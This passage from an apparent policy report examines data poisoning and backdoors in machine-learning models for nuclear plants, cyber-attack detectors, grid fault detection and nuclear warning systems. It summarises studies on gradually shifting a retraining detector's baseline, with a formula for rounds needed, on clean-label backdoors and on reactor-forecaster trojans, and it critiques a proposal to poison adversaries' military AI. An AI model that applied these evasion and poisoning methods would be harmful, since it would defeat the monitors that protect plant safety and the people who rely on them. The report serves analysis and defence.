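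Trimming the archive could even raise the accuracy that the developer measures. With the full archive, the first model wrongly reports 200 harmless marks as cracks in 10,000 photographs. If the developer tests the second model on photographs from the trimmed archive, it misses 100 cracks in 9,800. If both models get all the other photographs right, the first is 98% accurate and the second appears to be 99% accurate. On the plant's real walls, the second would miss 300 cracks in every 10,000 photographs, for an accuracy of 97%.

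A cautious plant would send an inspector even if the probability of a crack were below 50%. If the model flags any line with at least a 20% chance of being a crack, the attacker must remove more than 250 of the 300 crack photographs, and somebody is more likely to notice that many missing.

Regrouping training pictures can do similar damage without deleting any of them. A simpler program might measure the width of each line and assign it to the group with the nearest average. If harmless marks average 0.1 mm, hairline cracks 0.3 mm and wide cracks 1.1 mm, the boundary between harmless marks and hairline cracks is 0.2 mm. If someone merges equal numbers of hairline and wide cracks into one group called "cracks", the group's average is 0.7 mm and the boundary moves to 0.4 mm. The program then classifies a typical hairline crack as harmless, even though every picture in the merged group is correctly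 labeled. A large neural network could learn that the group contains two kinds of crack, so regrouping probably works best against simple models.

Checking the files one by one would not reveal either change, because each surviving photograph would still match its cryptographic hash. To detect the changes, the developer would need a trustworthy list of everything the archive should contain, or a separate count of cracks from the inspectors' own records. Intent would also be hard to prove. Eggers and Sample list under-sampling and over-sampling among the ordinary causes of bias, and an engineer who deleted what looked like near-duplicates could skew the model by accident.

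### Detectors that keep learning

An attacker may get repeated chances to change what a model classifies as normal, because developers often retrain industrial models already in service. Pumps wear, sensors drift and operators change their routines, so a model trained on last year's readings gradually becomes less accurate.

Data poisoning matters for the software that watches for cyber attacks. According to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025), nuclear facilities rely mainly on isolated networks, defences at the network's edge and software that recognises known attacks. Researchers are now testing machine-learning detectors, which learn a plant's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when it changes.

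*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) gave an early demonstration of how retraining exposes an attack detector to poisoning. The attacker in the paper controls one sensor and knows exactly how the detector works. The detector retrains only on readings that caused no alarm, so the attacker has to move the false readings away from the true values in small steps.

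The earlier example of a program that learns a normal reading of 10 shows the principle. Suppose it raises an alarm when a reading differs from normal by more than 2, and the attacker eventually wants it to accept 16. A false reading of 12 passes. If retraining gives new readings the same weight as everything learned before, normal becomes 11, and next time 13 will pass. With a tolerance τ and new readings making up a share p of each retraining,

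rounds of retraining needed = (target − start − τ) / (p × τ)

This gives (16 − 10 − 2) / (0.5 × 2) = 4 rounds. If the tolerance is 1 instead of 2, the attacker needs 10.

The experiment used recordings from a small-scale water-treatment plant in Singapore. The team simulated seven attacks in which a water-level sensor gives false readings, which could make a tank overflow or run dry. In the main tests, the simpler of the team's two poisoning methods got six of the attacks past the detector, regardless of how much data the detector examined at a time. The seventh also got through at the default alarm threshold, but when the team halved the threshold, it got through only if the detector examined the shortest stretches of data.

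Most of the attacks in the study required a lot of poisoned data, often more than the detector's original training data. Supplying that much takes a long time, which gives operators time to notice, and ordinary changes in the plant may undo the poisoning. The study tested the attacks on recorded data, not on a running plant.

Kravchik and colleagues found that a lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder, as in the toy example, though too low a threshold causes false alarms. Using longer stretches of data also helped, and lowered the detection score by only 2 to 4%. On artificial signals, they tried running two detectors together, one given short stretches and the other long ones. One attack needed 8 poisoned samples to defeat the short-stretch detector alone, 5 to defeat the long-stretch detector alone, and 62 to defeat both together.

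Nuclear plants may give attackers more sensors to choose from. *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (2026), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes networks of vibration, radiation, temperature and pressure sensors, many of them wireless, that feed machine learning in the nuclear industry. If a model retrains on those readings, anyone who controls a sensor can influence what the model learns. An insider might similarly influence software that monitors staff by copying slightly more files each month until heavy copying looks normal.

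Retraining can help the defender too. Spirito, Kerby and colleagues (2023), in *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks*, advise reactor developers to retrain models continuously before putting them into use, because this can remove a backdoor. In the language-model experiments, though, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly, and retraining on poisoned data could plant a new one. Spirito and colleagues also advise testing new data for anomalies and keeping old versions of each model, so that a plant can return to one from before the poisoning.

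### Backdoors in fault detection

Experiments on electricity grids come closer to showing what a backdoor could do to equipment monitoring. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (May 2026), Jean and Kuniyilh poisoned a model that looks for voltage faults in a simulated distribution network. They added a trigger to some readings from normal operation and kept the correct "no fault" label, which makes this a clean-label attack. When they then added a trigger to readings from a fault, the model tended to report no fault.

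The attack succeeded with 10% of the training data poisoned, and higher poisoning rates made it stronger. On clean data, the backdoored model averaged 84% accuracy, compared with 87% for a clean model. A plant that bought a finished model would have no clean version to compare it with, so it might well accept 84% as the best the supplier could do.

The attacker in this study takes some part in the training, sees how well the model is learning, and can alter live readings when the fault occurs. A dishonest supplier with an accomplice at the site might have this much access, but an outsider who planted some bad data would not.

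An older study, *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022), obtained a clearer result with a similar poisoning rate. It reports success rates above 98.4% against three kinds of model that locate faults in a simulated grid. The dataset had only 1,642 samples, 80% of them for training, so a 10% poisoning rate meant about 130 poisoned samples. Accuracy on clean data fell by 0.04 percentage points in one model and by more than 9 in another. Whether a plant's acceptance test catches the backdoor might therefore depend on the model's design.

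### A test on simulated reactor data

No public experiment appears to have used data from an operating power reactor to poison a model. The closest is *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023), which used a simulator of a pressurised water reactor connected to real industrial control hardware.

Researchers built machine-learning models for a future control system that would run a reactor with little human help. One model checked 70 readings for signs of a malfunction. Another classified whether a steam generator, which uses the reactor's heat to boil water, was running steadily or changing its output. A third predicted the steam generator's water flow and related readings. They built each model twice, once by hand and once with software that chooses the design automatically.

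They then changed the training data so that the flow of water into the steam generator always appeared to be at its maximum, and retrained the models. The malfunction detector and the steady-state model barely changed, but the forecasters became badly wrong. While the reactor was changing power, the average error of the hand-built forecaster rose about 25-fold and that of the automatically designed one about 500-fold. Because the malfunction detector did not flag the problem, a control system would have had no warning that the forecasts were unreliable.

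The same poisoned data pushed the two forecasters' predictions in opposite directions. The hand-built one predicted too little water, which could lead a control system to pump in too much. The other predicted about 210 kilograms per second too much, which could lead the control system to let the steam generator run dry. An attacker who did not know which design a plant used could have caused damage without being able to choose what kind.

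Spirito and Lamb call the change a trojan, a common name for a backdoor, but it had no trigger and the errors appeared in ordinary operation. That should make it easier to discover than a true backdoor. They left out the part of the control system that would choose an action, so the effects on the reactor are inferred from the bad forecasts. A journal article on the same work, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, concludes that neither way of building the models is inherently more secure.

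Other nuclear work has not yet filled the gap. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024) describes a South Korean system that diagnoses abnormal events and advises operators. The researchers planned to test it with hidden backdoors but reported no poisoning results. They worry most that the system could present a wrong diagnosis with high confidence and lead operators to make mistakes of their own.

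There also seems to be no published poisoning experiment on international safeguards, the inspections and measurements that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation in the AGN-201* (2025) describes using machine learning to look for suspicious operation of a research reactor, as a supplement to traditional methods. Poisoning would be a concern here because the inspected state runs the reactor that produces the data. If the state were already misusing the reactor while inspectors recorded a baseline, the model would learn that misuse as normal.

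### What limits the harm in a plant

A bad forecast is unlikely to cause a reactor accident by itself. Spirito and Lamb expect relief valves and emergency water injection to compensate for the control system's mistakes, so an attacker would have to defeat those safety systems separately. A second steam generator could also take over from the faulty one. They think the most plausible outcome is that operators shut the reactor down and investigate.

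Poisoned data cannot affect the protection a plant gets from conventional automatic controls, because they follow fixed rules. They close a valve or shut down the reactor when a reading crosses a limit that engineers have set. Comparing a model's predictions with physical measurements also helps. If a model predicts a water flow 210 kilograms per second higher than the flowmeter measures, the comparison shows that something is wrong.

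Human oversight is another safeguard. Sample and Eggers want people to keep the final decision and the power to override AI. An inspector can find a crack that a model has missed, but only if the plant still sends inspectors. Plants adopt these tools partly to save labour, and Spirito and Lamb describe autonomous control as a way to cut operating costs and the need for constant human surveillance. The savings may therefore come from removing the people who would have caught the model's errors.

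Security systems have fewer physical safeguards behind them than the reactor, which has devices such as relief valves. If a camera system mistakes an intruder for an employee, a physical safeguard is therefore less likely to limit the harm. Some facilities require two people for sensitive tasks, which helps if the second person checks independently instead of trusting the same screen. Eggers and Sample add that the person who confirms an alarm may make a mistake or be working for the attacker.

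### Rules for training data

In 2020, Eggers and Sample found no standard or guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the main standards bodies that dealt specifically with data security in nuclear facilities. Many countries had cybersecurity rules for nuclear plants, but these generally did not cover AI. Eggers and Sample recommended that plants follow general information-security standards in the meantime and that training courses for nuclear security staff cover the weaknesses of AI data.

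In 2023, Spirito and colleagues were still recommending that regulators extend their cybersecurity guidelines to AI and require guidelines for protecting information. They also wanted a risk assessment and a study of how staff would work with an AI system before any plant adopted it. These are researchers' proposals and do not bind any plant.

Nuclear plants already identify "critical digital assets", the equipment and software whose failure could endanger safety or security, and give them special protection. Chae and colleagues argue that plants using AI should identify critical data assets too. In the example about concrete, that would mean guarding the photographs as carefully as the software that analyzes them, and keeping a separate record of how many photographs there should be.

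## How false or suspect data affects decisions in a crisis

In a nuclear crisis, poisoned data could produce a false warning that leaders believe. Merely suspecting poisoning could lead them to dismiss a true warning. Players discussed both dangers in a table-top exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology published in February 2023. In such an exercise, people take roles in an invented crisis and talk through their decisions round by round.

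### An exercise with four fictional countries

The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance sponsored the study described in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). The bureau wanted to know how adding AI to NC3 might make a crisis less stable and which confidence-building measures might help. The wider project brought together AI researchers, particularly specialists in AI safety, and senior officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office. The institute kept their names secret and did not publish the number of players.

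The players acted as national security advisers to a leader in a crisis involving four fictional countries. Each main round gave AI a larger role, and two half-rounds brought in the adversary.

| Round | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | A country first adds AI to its nuclear systems |
| 1.5 | Adversaries try to match and outdo it |
| 2 | AI fuses several sources into one data stream |
| 3 | The fused stream feeds an algorithm that advises leaders |
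| 3.5 | An adversary attacks the decision support |
| 4 | The decision support also helps to choose targets |

Data poisoning was one of the players' major fears, and they often asked how they could be certain that nobody had poisoned their systems. They worried most when leaders relied on a single system that fused many data streams. This makes sense because an analyst who sees radar and satellite feeds separately may notice that they disagree, but if a model combines them first, the analyst sees only its answer. Wehsener and colleagues warn that analysts and policymakers often don't know what data an output is based on or whether someone has manipulated that data.

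Militaries already use data fusion on this scale in conventional warfare. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that more than 179 data feeds enter the Maven Smart System. The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson says the speed is making it harder for people to cross-check the results.

Some players suggested going back to the last trusted dataset if they suspected a breach, and others asked whether this was technically possible. It would require dated copies of the data, a good idea of when the tampering began, and time to retrain the model on the restored data. In the minutes after a missile warning, the only practical way to go back is to switch to an older model that is already saved and tested. That model might not recognise the adversary's newest missiles.

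Despite their doubts about the systems, the players were willing to keep them on during the crisis and measure their accuracy. Some would test the systems but not act on their output. However, this testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless its trigger happens to appear during the crisis.

One technical expert distinguished between using an algorithm to generate hypotheses and using the same algorithm to verify them. People still have to verify the algorithm's suggestion of an attack in the first case, but treat its answer as confirmation in the second. The technical players generally found the first use easier to defend. It is also safer against poisoning, provided that people verify the suggestion with data the algorithm has not already processed.

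### How much the exercise can prove

An exercise can reveal questions that advisers would ask and preparations that nobody has made, such as saving a trusted older model, but it cannot establish how often poisoning would succeed or what a real leader would do. The players' worry about attacks is also unsurprising, because the designers wrote an attack on decision support into the scenario. Wehsener and colleagues' claim that the study "validated many well-established risks" is therefore too strong.

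Wehsener and colleagues say the AI researchers among the players knew the right questions to ask, and that decision makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. The researchers questioned whether the fictional AI systems were realistic, which the policy specialists could not judge. Real advisers in a crisis might therefore be less alert to poisoning than these players were.

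The two groups also used the same words differently. To the researchers, "explainability" meant technical methods for showing how a model works. Policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. An official who hears that a warning system is explainable could therefore expect a clear account of why it raised an alarm, when the engineers have only a partial technical analysis.

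### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a liar can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake. Legal scholars call this benefit the "liar's dividend." The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025) adds that people may hesitate when they receive a genuine warning.

Wehsener and colleagues describe attackers who poison the data that algorithms use. Such an attack may leave the victim unable to decide or cause it to escalate by mistake. The players saw that a system without credibility could lead policymakers to "mistrust it when correct, and trust it when incorrect".

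An attacker might make a rival distrust its warning software without poisoning anything. For example, a state could leak a forged document claiming that it has corrupted the software. The rival could not easily disprove the claim, since ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor, so its officers may hesitate over the next alarm even if the software is clean. No public source describes a state trying this against a nuclear warning system.

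The bluff could also backfire. A rival that believes the bluff may inspect its models, rely more on other sensors or put its forces on higher alert. Wehsener and colleagues fear that AI attacks that undermine confidence in command systems would increase pressure on nuclear commanders to use their weapons before they lose them. If so, the bluff would make the rival more dangerous to the state that made it.

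Repeated false alarms, like rumours, can make people lose confidence in warnings. In 2018, people in Hawaii received a false official alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and the authorities took 38 minutes to correct it. CSIS's *Nuclear Mis- and Disinformation and Impacts to the American Public* raises the possibility that people who get several such warnings will start to ignore them. Officers who watch warning screens could lose confidence in the same way.

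### What an alarm is worth if the model may be backdoored

Some distrust is justified, and an invented example shows how much difference it can make. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a nuclear attack is under way at a given moment. A detector sounds in 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of moments when there is no attack.

Imagine a million such moments. An attack is under way in 1,000 of them, and the detector sounds in 990. In the other 999,000, it gives 999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

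990 / (990 + 999) ≈ 50%

This detector is very accurate, but an alarm still leaves the leader with even odds, because attacks are so rare.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has planted a backdoor in the detector's model. If so, there is a 20% chance that an adversary triggers a false alarm at a moment without an attack. Together these give a 1% chance of a triggered false alarm, or 9,990 cases among the 999,000. The remaining moments still produce about 989 ordinary false alarms. If the backdoor does not affect the detection of real attacks, the chance becomes

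990 / (990 + 9,990 + 989) ≈ 8%

A 5% chance that the system has a backdoor lowers the probability that an alarm is real from 50% to 8%. This is because the possible backdoor produces false alarms about ten times as often as ordinary error does, so it accounts for most of the alarms.

The 8% chance that the alarm is genuine depends on how likely the leader thinks a backdoor is, whether or not one exists. If 5% is a fair estimate of that likelihood, 8% is correct and the leader is right to be cautious. If the model is clean and an adversary's rumour created the suspicion, the alarm has a 50% chance of being genuine. The leader is then underrating the warning, and the gap between 8% and 50% is the liar's dividend.

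The starting probability also matters. If leaders already put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10, an alarm from the same suspect detector raises it to about 91%. An adversary who wanted leaders to believe a false alarm would therefore do best to trigger it during a severe crisis, when leaders have the least time to check it.

### What a second detector adds

A second detector can restore most of the lost confidence. Suppose it has the original error rates, no backdoor, and errors that are independent of the first detector's. It would sound in about 980 of the 990 real attacks that set off the first detector, but in only about 11 of the 10,979 false alarms. If both sound, the chance of an attack is

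980 / (980 + 11) ≈ 99%

If the second detector stays silent, the chance falls to about 0.09%, slightly below where it started.

The result is very different if the two detectors might share a backdoor. In that case, the table assumes that a trigger that sets off the first detector also sets off the second.

| What happens | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| One trusted detector sounds | 50% |
| One suspect detector sounds | 8% |
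| A suspect detector and an independent one both sound | 99% |
| Both sound, with a 10% chance that any backdoor in the first is also in the second | 49% |
| Both sound, and any backdoor in the first is certainly in the second | 9% |

Even a small chance that the detectors share a backdoor makes a second alarm much weaker evidence. In the 10% case, the shared backdoor produces about 999 of the 1,009 false double alarms, so a second alarm leaves the leader no surer than an alarm from a single trusted detector would. If any backdoor is certain to be in both detectors, the second alarm adds almost nothing.

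The United States requires two systems to determine independently that an attack has begun, according to Wehsener and colleagues. The policy is called dual phenomenology because the two systems should rely on different physical effects, such as the heat of a missile's engine and its radar reflection. This protects against a fault in one kind of sensor. But if both systems used machine learning, different sensors would not be enough, because both models could have been trained on the same corrupted data.

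The calculation holds only if the two models have separate training examples, with different people collecting, labeling and storing each set. The developers would also have to avoid fine-tuning both models from one base model or training both on the output of one teacher model. The models would need separate simulators too, since an error in a shared one could train both to make the same mistake.

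Complete separation of data sources may be impossible because the adversary causes some of the events they record. If a missile test is staged to mislead, the satellite and radar data from it will both be misleading. Pairing a learned model with a rule-based detector prevents poisoned training data from corrupting both, so replacing all of today's rule-based launch detection with machine learning could remove an independent check. A convincing decoy could still fool both kinds of detector.

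### Too little trust and too much

The players in the 2023 exercise trusted advice from people more than advice from machines. Wehsener and colleagues call this perhaps the most pronounced result of the study, though they did not measure how large the gap was. Some players argued that leaders are trained to allow for doubt in human intelligence but have no similar sense of how far to trust an algorithm. Several replied that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence.

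The players also discussed the opposite danger, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. In January 2026, researchers at Wharton, an American business school, found more recent evidence of this bias: people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. According to Defense One (2026), these users relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

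Both findings can be true. The players knew they were judging AI, had AI researchers in the room and had been asked to think about its risks. An analyst on a deadline, however, uses a chatbot to finish a task, and each good answer makes checking the next seem less worthwhile. The Wharton study did not include nuclear officers, who train for rare emergencies under strict procedures, so it cannot show how they would behave.

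Advice can also reach a leader without any indication that AI produced it. A president who distrusts AI might therefore accept an intelligence report that AI had drafted. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI across the nuclear enterprise may create false confidence in the information behind leaders' decisions. It therefore recommends that leaders examine conventional systems that feed into nuclear decisions as well as NC3 itself.

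### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report apparently circulated across the US military wrongly stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to board the ship when officials discovered the mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

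The error began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific on the ship's manifest. According to Lillis and Cohen, an analyst asked a chatbot about this material. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, the kind military officials trust, and sent it out.

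The military began planning to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that its author had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the material. They then called the operation off, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

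The evidence comes from four anonymous sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not learn what the cargo really was. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. China might have protested at a boarding without using force, though a clash between two nuclear powers was a real possibility.

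There is no public evidence that anyone poisoned the chatbot or planted the information it used. CNN's sources described the error as a hallucination, meaning the model generated plausible but false information, and one said there had been other such cases in the intelligence agencies. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, although a former senior official said the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial models.

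A poisoned answer could spread the same way. Nobody had to break into a weapon or a command network for the claim to spread, and the second use of AI made it look like finished intelligence. The chatbot had also combined public and secret sources before anyone else saw the result, so a reader could easily have mistaken a single faulty inference for agreement between several sources.

People stopped the operation after going back to the material behind the report. CNN's account does not explain why they did so, or mention any automatic safeguard that caught the error. It describes a decentralised effort in which parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no common standard for verifying what the tools produce. Catching the error may have depended on a few people being sceptical at the right time.

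Checking a claim against other records would be less reliable against deliberate poisoning than against an accidental error. Someone who compares an invented cargo with the ship's manifest has a good chance of finding the mistake. But if an attacker had also planted false shipping records on the web, the same person might find records that appear to support the claim. Officials would need a source the attacker could not reach, such as an inspection in port. They would also need time, and they would have far less of it after a missile warning than when intercepting a ship.

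Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded by requesting inspector-general investigations. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they argued that no intelligence report should contain AI-generated errors, particularly one that could prompt action "against a nuclear-armed adversary". They also asked investigators to look for other serious failures the military had not disclosed.

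The letter also cited a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The strike hit a school and killed an estimated 120 children. The role of AI is disputed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes the strike to an analyst's note that others missed and to systems that did not exchange information. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. None of these accounts suggests poisoning, but an outdated record can be as harmful as a planted one if nobody checks it before a strike.

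In 2022, the Pentagon chose the office that handles such safeguards to oversee the department's responsible use of AI. By February 2026, shortly before the ship incident, the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

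## The proposal to poison an adversary's training data

The players in the 2023 exercise feared that leaders would stop trusting their own warning systems, but a state might want a rival's leaders to lose that trust. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data used to train its adversaries' military AI. Conti, an Army lawyer, was taking a graduate law course when he wrote the article, which was published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The article gives his own view, not government policy, and does not discuss nuclear weapons.

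### What Conti expects poisoning to achieve

Conti mainly argues that corrupting data is fairly cheap while finding and repairing the damage is expensive, so poisoning would hurt technologically advanced adversaries most. Hershkovitz sees the same imbalance from the defender's side. Conti also sees an advantage in American agencies being able to poison the data in peacetime. A rival's drones might then already be prone to misidentify American vehicles when a war began, and the United States could deny any involvement.

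He thinks poisoning would help even if the rival suspected it, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may hesitate or return to slower human decisions. But that distrust would conflict with his hope of planting lasting backdoors. A backdoor is useful only while the rival trusts the model enough to use it, and a rival who loses that trust will probably retrain or replace the model.

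Conti cites no experiment or operation in which poisoning defeated a military system. He begins by promising a "decisive asymmetric advantage". Later, he cautions against claiming that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification" and says instead that it may make it more likely. This weaker claim is closer to the modest results of the Dutch experiments on military vehicles.

He thinks recruiting an insider would be the surest but riskiest way into a closed dataset. As evidence of the opportunity, he cites Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which reports that over 90% of Chinese students who come to the United States for AI doctorates stay after graduating. But those who stay aren't working in Chinese military laboratories, so the figure is weak evidence that anyone could reach the data there.

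### The legal authority he invokes

Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence, defines covert action as activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without open acknowledgement of the American role. The president must approve it in a formal finding and notify Congress. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition. Under his proposal, intelligence agencies would lead, and the Defense Department would supply technical help and specialists. He cites as precedent the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, in which several agencies worked with the military. The raid supports this division of labour but not the secrecy, since President Obama announced it within hours.

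Conti also relies on a Pentagon manual on intelligence activities, which he says permits intelligence staff to access or exploit foreign military technology. But he does not show that permission to read a rival's data also covers corrupting it.

The safeguards may be weaker than Conti suggests. In the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which are exempt from the covert-action law. The armed forces might therefore be able to poison a dataset under their ordinary authority, in Title 10 of the US Code, without the presidential finding that he presents as a source of democratic accountability. American law also determines only who in Washington may approve such an operation, and international law may still forbid it.

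### The limits he admits

Conti expects adversaries to defend themselves by vetting their data and monitoring their models, and to poison American systems in return. He thinks the United States is particularly vulnerable because its military systems use open-source, commercial and foreign data. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) similarly warns that the Pentagon is funding tools to detect fake images, video and audio while adversaries poison the models that analysts use to tell real from fake. The United States therefore has a good deal to lose if poisoning becomes normal practice.

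He also concedes that an adversary might keep using a corrupted system that was still destructive. If the system then harmed civilians, the adversary could blame the United States. He proposes careful targeting, ethical oversight and information campaigns prepared in advance to shape world opinion. The campaigns might protect America's reputation but would not help the victims. He accepts that poisoning could erode trust in AI worldwide, but considers this justified to protect national security and the lives of American troops.

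### Similar ideas in the United States, China and Russia

Conti was not the first American to suggest this. In March 2025, C4ISRNET's opinion article *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* called for "polluting" Chinese language models. The Atlantic Council's *Information Fires* (2026) argues more broadly for disrupting an adversary's command, sensing and targeting systems before a war starts, to gain an advantage and deter the war. Conti's proposal would be one way to do this.

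Chinese military writers discuss much the same thing. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an American study of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), found that these writers expect armed forces to manipulate an adversary's data and algorithms to influence what it perceives. According to Singer and Graham, the newspaper *PLA Daily* described "counter-AI warfare" in May 2025 as a combined attack on data, algorithms and computing power. They also cite a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists data pollution and backdoors among the available techniques.

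China also has reason to feel exposed. Recorded Future (2025), a commercial intelligence firm, judges that the PLA probably fears foreign services using AI-generated material to mislead its intelligence staff. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that Chinese defence experts worry about how well their forces collect and manage data and test their systems.

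Two Russian articles are less direct. *Battlefield informatization*, by Tikhanychev, who works for a private technology company, examines how to control an enemy by distorting information about one's own troops and goals. This is a general theory of deception, not official doctrine. *Modeling Scenarios of Destructive Impact on the Integrity of Machine Learning Models*, by Menisov and Lomako (2025) of a Russian military space academy, treats poisoning only as a threat to defend against. They worry about open datasets and models trained by outsiders, and they adapt epidemic equations to estimate how damage spreads through a neural network. But their tests on language models altered the text given to trained models, so the results provide little evidence about poisoned training data.

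Each side can read the other's articles as a sign of hostile intent. A Chinese officer who reads Conti's proposal has a good argument for preparing to do the same to the United States, even though it is one major's opinion.

### Civilians who use the same data

In *The Data Is the Target*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the spread of decision-support software makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, because such tools analyse large amounts of data. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting this software, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases. Bresnick and Probasco warn that the implications for civilian uses of data could be profound.

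The danger is easy to see with a shared source such as shipping records. Suppose a state plants false ship movements in a public archive to mislead a rival's naval model. Insurers, port authorities and rescue services may train models on the same archive. If there are 40 such users and each has a 2% chance of making a serious error because of the false records, the chance that at least one does so is

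1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

assuming the errors are independent. The attacker probably cannot find out whether the real number of users is 4 or 4,000. Its own armed forces and allies may be among them.

Such an error could be dangerous in medicine. Hershkovitz cites a 2018 study in which small changes to the data led models to recommend dangerous doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. *AI也可能被“投毒”* ("AI can be poisoned too") (Chen, 2025), an article in a Chinese popular-science newspaper, warns of false investment tips and wrong diagnoses that delay treatment. A military planner would not intend any of this, but a model cannot distinguish examples meant for it from those meant for another model.

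Poisoning a closed military dataset carries much less of this risk, but it is much harder, which makes it tempting to poison the public sources instead.

### Why nuclear systems change the calculation

Conti counts delays, misfires and overcorrections by the adversary as gains. They might be gains in a tank battle, but in a nuclear crisis an overcorrection could mean putting missiles on alert, and a misfire could kill millions of people in the country that poisoned the data.

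An attacker who corrupts a warning system may also be unable to control which way it errs. Someone trying to make a rival's detector miss missiles could instead make it report missiles that do not exist, much as the same poisoned data pushed the two reactor forecasters in opposite directions.

The detector from the earlier crisis example shows how this would mislead a leader. Its alarm meant a 50% chance of attack when an attack was under way in 1 in 1,000 moments. Suppose a botched attempt to blind it raises its false-alarm rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and leaves its detection of real attacks unchanged. In a million moments it still sounds in 990 real attacks, but it now gives 9,990 false alarms, so the chance that an alarm is real is

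990 / (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

Because the poisoning is secret, the leader still believes the figure is 50%. The false alarms would also be about missiles from the attacker's own country or its allies, since those are what the detector watches for.

Successful poisoning is also dangerous, because a nuclear state that discovers someone has blinded its warning system may conclude that a first strike is coming. The attacker could insist that it only wanted an advantage in a conventional war, but its rival would have little reason to believe it.

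Conti's main safeguard is a trigger that works only in clearly defined military situations. That would reduce accidents, but the attacker would have almost no way to check that nothing else activated the backdoor. In the language-model experiments, near-matches to the trigger sometimes activated backdoors.

Planners could leave nuclear systems alone, as a supporter of poisoning might suggest, only if they knew which data those systems use. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that integrating nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan for linking command systems across all its forces. If a rival poisoned data for the conventional side of that network, the corruption could unintentionally reach American nuclear commanders. Outsiders know less about how China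 and Russia connect their systems, which is a reason for American planners to be more cautious.

Poisoning public sources could also interfere with attempts to calm a crisis. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes the PLA's interest in AI that processes huge amounts of open-source data for strategic decisions, and concludes that the United States must rethink how it signals its intentions. If an American agency had trained such a system to misread reports of American troop movements, the system might mistake a real withdrawal for a deployment.

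If the United States were known to poison its rivals' data, Chinese officers facing a serious software fault might suspect sabotage first, and even a fault with an ordinary cause could become a political problem. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that foreign interference becomes harder to distinguish from a malfunction as military AI grows more complex. The weak testing that worries Chinese experts makes malfunctions more likely.

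### Is sabotage better than bombing?

The best argument for poisoning an adversary's training data is that it may do less harm than attacking data centres, which armies already do. Early in its 2026 war with the United States, Iran struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. The damage was moderate, but it disrupted services from banking to consumer apps. Ukraine attacked data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex that autumn, and O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects armies to treat such sites as legitimate targets from now on. Poisoning one military model could disable a rival's targeting system without killing data centre staff or cutting off civilians' access to banking.

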